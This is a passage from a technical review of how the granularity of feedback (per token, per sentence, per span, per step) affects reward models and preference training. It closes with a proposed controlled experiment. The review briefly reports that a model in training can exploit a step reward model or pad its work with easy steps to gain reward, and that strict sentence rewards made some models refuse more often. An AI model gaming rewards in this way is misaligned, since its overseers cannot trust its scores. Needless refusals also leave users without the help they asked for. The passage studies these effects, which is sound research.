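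Developers have tried both strengthening and weakening the emphasis on openings. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) gives early tokens more weight in DPO and reports better results than ordinary DPO on several benchmarks. If the weight fell by 1% with each token, the 200th would count for about 13% as much as the first, so a late error would have little influence. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, and the effect of training reached further into the response. At positions 20 to 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe text averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under ordinary DPO. The concentration on openings therefore comes partly from how developers train, and they can reduce it.

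### A running estimate of the final score

Reading a reward model's output at each token doesn't usually show which words lowered its score, because ordinary training uses only the output at the last token and doesn't make the earlier ones meaningful. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this with reward models trained on Skywork. Standard models ranked pairs of responses correctly 84% to 94% of the time at the end of the responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time halfway through, where chance is 50%.

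Nikulkov's remedy is to train the output at every token to forecast the final score. Write rₖ for the output after token k and r for the final score. The new loss adds two penalties to the usual Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × Σₖ (rₖ − r)² + 0.1 × Σₖ (rₖ₋₁ − rₖ)²

Both penalties apply to each response in the pair. The penalty with weight 0.01 pulls every output towards the final score, and the penalty with weight 0.1 discourages jumps between the outputs at neighbouring tokens. For both, training adjusts only the earlier output and treats the later one as a fixed target. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so each output should approach the average final score of responses that begin the same way. The difference rₖ − rₖ₋₁ then works like the credit Aₜ.

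With the largest model Nikulkov tested, accuracy halfway through the response rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy at the end barely changed (93.5% to 93.6%). The smallest models gained much less. The largest model's result supports Qi and colleagues' finding that the first half of a Skywork response contains most of what is needed to predict the label, though both results come from the same dataset and mostly the same AI-made labels.

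The running score can react to a specific error. One response to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. Nikulkov's model sharply lowered its score at that number and partly raised it again as correct numbers followed, while a standard reward model's outputs fluctuated throughout. On ProcessBench, the collection of maths solutions with first-error labels, a version trained on maths using only the correctness of final answers averaged an F1 score of 44.9 out of 100. A much larger model trained on labelled steps scored 78.3, so forecasting the outcome was a poor substitute for step labels.

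Even with a perfect forecast, some of the blame can fall on text that annotators didn't mind. Suppose they mind only wrong endings, and a wrong ending lowers the score by 1 point. In the training data, confident and hedged openings are equally common, and 60% of the confident ones lead to a wrong ending, compared with 20% of the hedged ones. The forecast starts at −0.4, the average over both. It falls to −0.6 after B's confident opening and reaches −1 after the wrong conversion (ignoring the small changes in between), so the opening gets a third of the blame.

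Whether this blame is useful depends on which model wrote the responses. If the model in training wrote them all, the penalty on the opening is justified, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far and goes wrong more often after a confident opening. But if a weak model wrote most of the confident responses and a strong one most of the hedged ones, the opening only indicates which model wrote the response. A model that learned to hedge from this data would be no better at converting hours. Nikulkov recognises that the forecast reflects the expected outcome rather than the quality of the text so far, and that it depends on which model writes the continuation.

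*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains a reward model on partial responses, so that the model ranks the beginnings of two responses the same way it ranks the complete responses. It discards partial pairs that violate this consistency. Consistency can be the wrong goal when the error comes late. Before the last sentence, B is as correct as A and shows more of its working, so an annotator who saw only the beginnings might reasonably prefer B.

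### Editing a response and scoring it again

An edit test can show which rule a reward model has learned. A researcher changes one feature of a response and checks whether the score changes. Fein and colleagues did this when they put a hedge in front of correct answers. *DynaCF* (2026) gives two general measures, using rewrites of the preferred response that keep its content and change only surface features such as tone or formatting. With r for the score, they compare the original margin with the margin after the edit:

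m = r(preferred) − r(rejected)

m′ = r(edited preferred) − r(rejected)

The size of the change, |m − m′|, measures how sensitive the reward model is to the edit, and a negative m′ means the edit reversed the model's preference. If a researcher replaced A's hedge in the trip example with "This is a simple calculation," the margin between A and B would stay at 1 under the ending rule but fall to 0 under the opening rule.

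*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test with edits in both directions. A language model proposed a behaviour that might explain why two responses scored differently. The researchers then had the behaviour added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one, with as little other change as possible. The explanation passed only if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

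Plausible explanations often failed. GPT-4o's explanations passed both parts of the test 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Random score changes would pass about 25% of the time if any movement in the right direction counts as a pass. He and colleagues then trained smaller models on the outcomes of such tests, and those models' explanations passed 38% to 48% of the time. By this standard, even models trained on how a reward model's scores changed were usually wrong about why one response had scored higher.

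Some of the failures may come from the test. A behaviour can matter in only one direction, for instance if adding a first example improves a response but removing one of three examples makes no difference. Rewriting can also change more than the researcher intended. Comparing two rewritten versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, reduces that problem.

In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers deleted either the most common tokens or all the others from pairs of responses in HH-RLHF, then scored what was left with a reward model. Without the common tokens, the model still gave the higher score to the response people had preferred in 61.4% of pairs, and the gap between scores was much larger than with the common tokens alone. That is almost as often as Anthropic's own researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators. These results suggest that common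 words contribute less to preferences than rarer ones, although deleting words also damages the grammar and meaning of what remains. A hedge such as "I may be missing something" consists almost entirely of common words, so deleting them would probably remove most of the hedge and leave any figures in place.

An edit test on a reward model takes very little compute, so researchers could try thousands of edits and show annotators only the few that change the score most. If removing A's hedge raised the score by several points but hardly affected annotators' choices, the reward model would have learned to penalise a passage that annotators did not mind. If their choices changed as well, the reward model would have learned a real preference whose location the original labels did not record.

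## What happens when models are trained on feedback of different granularity

Feedback on sentences or spans should help training correct the right part of a response, because it marks the location of the fault, which a preference label omits. Experiments since 2022 mostly favor finer feedback, but few isolate the effect of marking the location. Finer feedback usually comes with something else, such as an extra reward model, a corrected text or separate scores for different kinds of error, any of which could improve a model by itself.

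### Rewards for each sentence

Wu and colleagues ran one of the cleanest comparisons, on toxic language. They gave GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, sentences from the web that tend to draw offensive continuations. The reward came from Perspective, a classifier that scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Write P for its score. One version of the model received a single reward of 1 − P(whole text) at the end. The other received a reward after each sentence j:

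P(text before sentence j) − P(text up to the end of sentence j)

When these rewards are added up over a whole text, the middle terms cancel, and the total differs from the single reward only by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. Both versions therefore had the same goal. They also used the same classifier and training algorithm (PPO), and differed only in when the model received the reward.

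The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score and averaged it over the prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole response and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. But the Perspective classifier supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the result shows only that the model learned to produce text that Perspective scores as less toxic. No annotator confirmed that the text was less offensive. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, so each had few sentences to reward separately.

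For longer answers, Wu and colleagues used human marks. They trained T5-large, a Google model, to answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages, and built three reward models from the annotators' error marks, for relevance (each part of a sentence), facts (each sentence) and completeness (the whole response). The combined reward at token t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = T(k, j)] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β log (π(yₜ | …) / π₀(yₜ | …))

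Here k is the type of error, j is a segment of text, and T(k, j) is the last token of that segment. The square bracket equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. For relevance and facts, Rₖ(j) is +1 if the segment looks clean and −1 if it looks faulty. For completeness, it is a continuous score. The weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance and completeness and 0.5 for facts. The final term applies at every token and penalizes drift from the starting model, π₀.

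Feedback can locate an error exactly and still favor the response that contains it. In the trip example, the formula correctly puts the penalty for the wrong time at the end of Response B's last sentence. But suppose the reward models classify every segment correctly and count both A's hedge and "This is a simple calculation" as irrelevant. Leaving completeness aside, A then scores 0.8 and B scores 1.9, because B is rewarded for more clean segments. Deleting A's hedge would raise A's score by 0.3.

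The comparison model learned from ordinary preferences, which the same annotators gave for the same questions. Both models started from the same version of T5 and trained with PPO, and both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. These are the automatic scores on test questions:

| Measure | Before PPO | Trained on preferences | Trained on marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence parts predicted relevant | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
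| Sentences predicted factually sound | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
| Completeness score | −0.053 | 0.101 | 0.139 |

The scores come from the same three reward models that trained the second system, which gives it an advantage. But annotators who marked errors in 200 test answers also found fewer irrelevant and false passages in the second system's output. They judged its answer more complete than the preference-trained model's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred its answer overall in 30.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 24.5%. If the overall comparison covered the same 200 answers, the difference in overall preference could easily be chance, while the difference in completeness probably isn't.

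Completeness is the only category in which the feedback wasn't tied to a location in the response, so the gain there must come from something else, probably from asking a narrower question. The completeness reward model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the preference reward model matched the annotators' choices 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues changed both the size of the unit and the kind of question, so we can't tell from their human results how much location contributed.

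Reducing one type of error could also increase another. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied large parts of the passages. When they raised its weight from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became shorter, but the share of factually sound sentences fell from 81.6% to 76.0%. A developer could raise that weight to get fewer hedges, but might lose accuracy.

### Repairing the spans people disliked

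CH-Wang and colleagues instead used highlighted spans to revise responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that had written the responses, rewrote the disliked spans one at a time from left to right, guided by the annotator's complaints. Each rewrite produced a new version of the response, and the researchers trained the same model to prefer later versions to earlier ones.

This puts the location of the fault into the pair itself. Because DPO gives tokens in the preferred and rejected responses equal and opposite weight, the updates for everything before the repaired span cancel exactly. Only the tokens from the repair onwards affect the model, and no token needs a weight of its own. (Tokens after the repair don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs.)

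Four people judged 263 comparisons between the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts. The results are given as Elo ratings, which come from chess; a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Human Elo | 95% interval for the gap from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary responses | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and repair of the first disliked span | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
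| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | (best) |

If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. Only the model trained on ordinary pairs is clearly worse than the best model, which was trained on all the stepwise edits. Even that gap may be small, since the best model could win anywhere from 51% to 81% of the time. The other rankings are uncertain. People judged each pair of the seven models, two of them baselines, only about 12 times.

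In 2,898 comparisons by an automatic judge based on GPT-4, the model trained on first repairs was more clearly behind, scoring 1435 against 1629 for the model trained on all stepwise edits. The model trained on full rewrites scored 1617, again too close to the top score to tell the two apart.

The gap between ordinary pairs and repairs doesn't isolate the value of locating the fault. A repair also supplies better wording, whereas an ordinary pair contains only what the model wrote. The other four models in the table were also fine-tuned on the finished rewrites before preference training. That step alone didn't help (1377, against 1383 for the original model), but it may have prepared them to learn more from the pairs. The researchers also chose the training loss separately for each method, and the one they used for ordinary pairs differed from the rest. With DPO, training on stepwise edits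 sometimes collapsed completely.

A fairer test of location compares full rewrites with the reduced set of stepwise edits. Both use the same complaints, the same rewriting model and the same number of pairs, but the stepwise pairs isolate one fault at a time. The difference is 8 points in human judgments and −15 in automatic ones, so isolating each fault had no detectable benefit. The highlights may still have helped Llama decide what to rewrite. Testing this would require giving Llama the complaints without the highlights, or with the highlights moved to other sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest that these changes could have little effect, since professional writers ranked a model's edits equally highly whether a writer or the model had chosen the spans.

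### Process and outcome supervision in 2022 and 2023

Maths problems allow a more direct comparison, because a program can check the final answer while people check the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer came from faulty reasoning.

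| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that reached the right answer, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, outcome reward model selects | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, step reward model selects | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The top two rows show the purest form of each approach. Final answers were about equally good, but the model that learned only from final answers reasoned worse. The error rates for reasoning are rough. If an error counts only when both annotators marked it, the rate is 7.9% for that model and 4.8% for the other. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%. The model trained on final answers also learned from its own solutions, while the other learned from people's.

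In the bottom two rows, the same model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and only the reward model that helped choose among them changed. Step labels made little difference here. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with outcome labels 77%. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. Outcome labels can therefore teach a reward model to locate errors, at least when errors usually lead to a wrong final answer.

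They warn that this may not hold outside maths, because bad behaviour in other domains can lead to a good rating. It wouldn't hold for hedges either, since a hedge doesn't affect an outcome label, though a reward model might learn that hedged answers are more often wrong.

Lightman and colleagues found a larger benefit on harder problems. Their best step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when choosing among many written by a version of GPT-4. On about 230 recent exam questions in maths and science, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained model. But the outcome-trained model learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, and the ones people labelled for the step-trained model were chosen to be convincing but wrong.

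The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment that varied only the feedback. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with 1 to 200 solutions per problem, using three kinds of feedback. One kind marked each step up to the first error, one recorded only whether the whole solution was sound, and one recorded only whether the final answer matched the correct answer. The large step-trained reward model supplied the first two kinds because human annotators would have cost too much. Each small reward model then chose among 500 solutions per problem.

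Reward models trained on step labels performed best at every training set size. Those trained on labels for whether the whole solution was sound came second, ahead of those trained on answer checking, because their labels didn't count right answers with wrong reasoning as correct. The difference between step labels and whole-solution labels is the best early evidence that locating errors helps, since both came from the same judge and covered the same text. It shows that locating errors makes a reward model better at choosing solutions, but Lightman and colleagues did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions.

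### Step rewards in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since trained many reasoning models on outcome rewards alone, following DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a check on the final answer is reliable and hard to exploit, while a step reward model is itself a trained model that can be biased or poorly calibrated, and the model in training can learn to exploit it. Recent methods therefore tend to keep the outcome reward and add step rewards to it.

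When a model is rewarded only for its final answer, many steps get the wrong reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and judged each step independently. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have earned the same reward as the correct ones. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have received the same penalty as the wrong ones.

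*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three granularities of reward in one setting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with GRPO, averaged 48.0% accuracy on seven maths benchmarks with outcome rewards alone, 50.6% with an added reward for each step, and 53.8% with P2T, a method that also divides each step's reward unevenly among its tokens. The first gain could come from the extra information in the step reward model. The second comes from how P2T distributes the reward, since the reward model is the same.

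P2T estimates how much the step's score would change if a neutral token replaced each token in turn. Write Iᵢ for that change and R for the reward of the step. Token i then receives

R × (1 + 0.5 × |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|)

where the sum covers all the tokens in the step. Suppose B's final step gets a reward of −1 and "25" accounts for 60% of the total influence. "25" would get −1.3, and a word with 2% of the influence would get −1.01. The blame is therefore only slightly concentrated.

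P2T may not work by finding the faulty words. Its formula ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, so in a wrong step it also gives extra blame to tokens that made the step look better. Yet taking the direction into account lowered accuracy to 52.6%. The choice of step reward model also mattered about as much as the whole method, with accuracy at 50.0% for the weakest of three.

Other experiments suggest that step rewards matter more for some tasks than others. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) changed only the balance between two rewards, one for the correct answer and one for matching a reference line of reasoning. When the reasoning reward had no weight, training made the model worse at abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts. A weight of 20% was enough to reverse the decline.

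Rewarding reasoning can also change which errors remain. *Miracle steps* are jumps to a correct answer that the preceding work doesn't justify. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), scoring the reasoning against a checklist reduced them from 175 to 50. Solutions also became longer and had more minor flaws, which the paper attributes to more detailed working. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can make reasoning needlessly long unless something limits the total.

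In *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), small models received feedback on the first error in their physics solutions. Calculation errors fell by up to 33.4%, but misapplied concepts remained the most persistent problem, at more than 42% in every condition. Locating an error may help more when a local change can fix it, as it can for B's wrong conversion but not for choosing the wrong method to find an average speed.

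### Giving some tokens more weight

Several methods from 2026 keep one reward for the whole response but give some tokens a larger share of it. They choose these tokens in different ways, and almost none of the methods relies on people to mark them.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, work with tasks that have several automatic checks. A database query, for example, must have the right format, run without errors and return the right result. After the model has written a response, their method feeds the response back through the model twice, with and without the information behind one of the checks. Tokens whose predictions change most count as relevant to that check. If qₜ is the size of the change at token t and q̄ is the average over the response, the token's weight is

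wₜ = 0.5 + 0.5 × qₜ / q̄

The weights average 1, so the response's total credit doesn't change. A token four times as relevant as average gets a weight of 2.5, and a completely irrelevant one still gets 0.5. In one example, a query used "at least" where it needed "more than", and most of the penalty for the wrong result fell on that comparison.

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different weights on different tokens, and its accuracy on six sets of database questions averaged 73.15%, compared with 71.55% when every token had the same weight. When they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.03%. The shuffled weights were just as uneven, so the improvement must have come from assigning them to the right tokens. Most other studies lack this control.

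The method still locates the relevant text only roughly. Some instructions can be checked by looking at a known part of the response, such as a required closing phrase. When the model followed these instructions, Zhai and colleagues found that this part received about 30% of the relevance while making up roughly a tenth of the text. Training improved even though most of the relevance fell elsewhere. On tool-calling tasks, which had only two checks, final accuracy was close to that of uniform weights, but the model learned much faster. After ten training steps, it used the required format 97% of the time, compared with 2% with uniform weights.

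In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviews a web application written by the model in training, lists the requirements that the application fails, and quotes the code probably responsible. Quoted code gets a weight of 3, related code gets 1.5 and everything else gets 1. These weights apply only when the application scores below its group's average. In better applications, the faulty code gets a weight of 1 and the rest gets 1.2, so that training doesn't strongly reinforce a mistake in an otherwise good attempt.

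Adding these weights to an unchanged reward raised the pass rate on a benchmark of small web applications from 33.00% to 41.25%. Penalising the faulty code in every application, including the good ones, gave only 37.00%. So besides locating the fault correctly, training has to combine that location sensibly with the judgment of the whole response. Jin and colleagues didn't test shuffled weights, and because their weights don't average 1, some of the gain may come from larger updates on bad responses.

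People wrote the principles behind the requirements but marked no code. *S2T-RLHF* also uses no human marks. It divides the reward for a whole response fairly evenly among its sentences, so that no important sentence gets too little, and then divides each sentence's share more selectively among its tokens.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, came closer to human attribution. The team collected conversations between the company's software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model judge from each reply whether the user was satisfied with the assistant's previous turn. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of user messages were judged negative and 3.5% positive. Like CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators, these users criticised much more often than they praised.

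The team then trained on each turn as a span S. For every span, the method adds up how much more probable its tokens have become since the start of training:

r(S) = Σₜ log (π(yₜ | …) / π₀(yₜ | …))

Training pushes r(S) above a running average for approved spans and below it for rejected ones. Each token in a span gets the same push. A turn may contain dozens of actions, so this method can identify the faulty turn in a long conversation but not the faulty action within that turn.

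On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the model solved 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for one that imitated the conversations and ignored the reactions. This shows that the reactions are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because the baseline used no feedback. A better baseline would apply the same method to whole conversations.

The team also trained models to imitate the conversations with less weight on the rejected turns. Across three versions of SWE-bench, giving those turns no weight reduced the average score from 41.8% to 37.2%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. Even a turn that annoyed the user evidently contains much worth learning, and the same is probably true of a chatbot response with one bad sentence.

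### Hedged openings and late errors

No published experiment appears to have trained models on feedback of different granularity and then measured how often they open with a hedge or where their errors occur, though a few have come close.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) rewarded long answers only if evidence supported every sentence. Within a few training steps, answers became much shorter, and some models increasingly refused to answer. This kind of reward favours short answers. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a two-sentence answer earns the reward about 90% of the time, and a ten-sentence answer about 60%. Giving partial credit for supported sentences, along with credit for covering what the question needs, reduced the problem. Combining sentence-level judgments into one strict verdict can therefore encourage caution, but the paper measured length and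 refusal, not hedged openings.

The hedging penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* is the same wherever a hedge appears in the caption. Each hedge beyond the free allowance multiplies the reward for the whole caption by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The reward doesn't indicate which words to remove.

The closest evidence on late errors shows where a model makes mistakes before any training to correct them. *Self-Play Enhancement via Advantage-Weighted Refinement in Online Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a language model to find the first error in 200 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The error was in the last quarter of the response in 30.4% of cases on general knowledge questions and 33.2% on maths, compared with 25% if errors were evenly spread. The paper uses this to justify concentrating its corrections on the ends of responses. These percentages may be too high, because the checker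 knew that the answers were wrong, and the checkers in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment tended to choose later steps when they knew the correct answer.

Some reward schemes account for where an error occurs. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one in which a wrong solution earns more if a larger fraction of its steps come before the first error. Response B, with three sound sentences out of four, would earn more than a response that went wrong immediately. However, the reward goes to the response as a whole, so Response B's wrong ending gets the same credit as its correct division. A model could also raise its reward by adding easy, correct steps before its first error, which would move errors later without preventing any.

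The missing experiment would start with one model and one set of responses. Annotators would judge each response and mark its faults, and the researchers would train four copies of the model:

| Copy | How training uses the judgments |
|---|---|
| Whole response | One score, shared equally by all tokens |
| Sentence | The same total, concentrated on sentences that contain a mark |
| Span | The same total, concentrated on the marked words |
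| Shuffled | As for spans, but with the marks moved to random places |

Keeping the total the same, as Wu and colleagues did with toxicity, would prevent one copy from receiving stronger feedback. The shuffled copy would show whether any benefit came from the location of the marks. All four should be trained with the same loss, and none should be trained on rewritten text. Each copy would need several training runs, because two runs on identical data can differ.

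They would then count hedged openings separately for correct and incorrect answers, since a model that drops its hedges only when it is right has improved. Detecting a fall in the rate of hedged openings from 20% to 15% takes about 900 responses per copy. For late errors, they should take the responses that are still correct when each part begins and calculate how often the first error occurs in that part. Counting only wrong answers would hide an improvement that turned some of them into correct ones.

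Finer feedback might not reduce late errors. If annotators stop reading before the last sentence, they leave its errors unmarked, and the span-trained copy would treat a wrong ending as acceptable. The researchers should plant some errors themselves and train another copy with every planted error marked. If that copy made fewer late errors than the one trained on annotators' marks, the cause would be the errors that annotators miss.

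Training on marked spans should preserve hedges if annotators reject hedged responses because the answers are wrong. But if the guidelines require annotators to mark anything irrelevant, as Wu and colleagues' did, it could remove hedges faster than training on ordinary preferences would.

CH-Wang and colleagues' data could be used to test, with less work, whether the position of feedback matters. One model could be trained on repairs to only the first disliked span in each response, and another on repairs to only the last. Both would train on the same number of pairs, with one repair per pair. If the second model made fewer errors late in its responses, that would show that the position of the feedback matters as well as its size.
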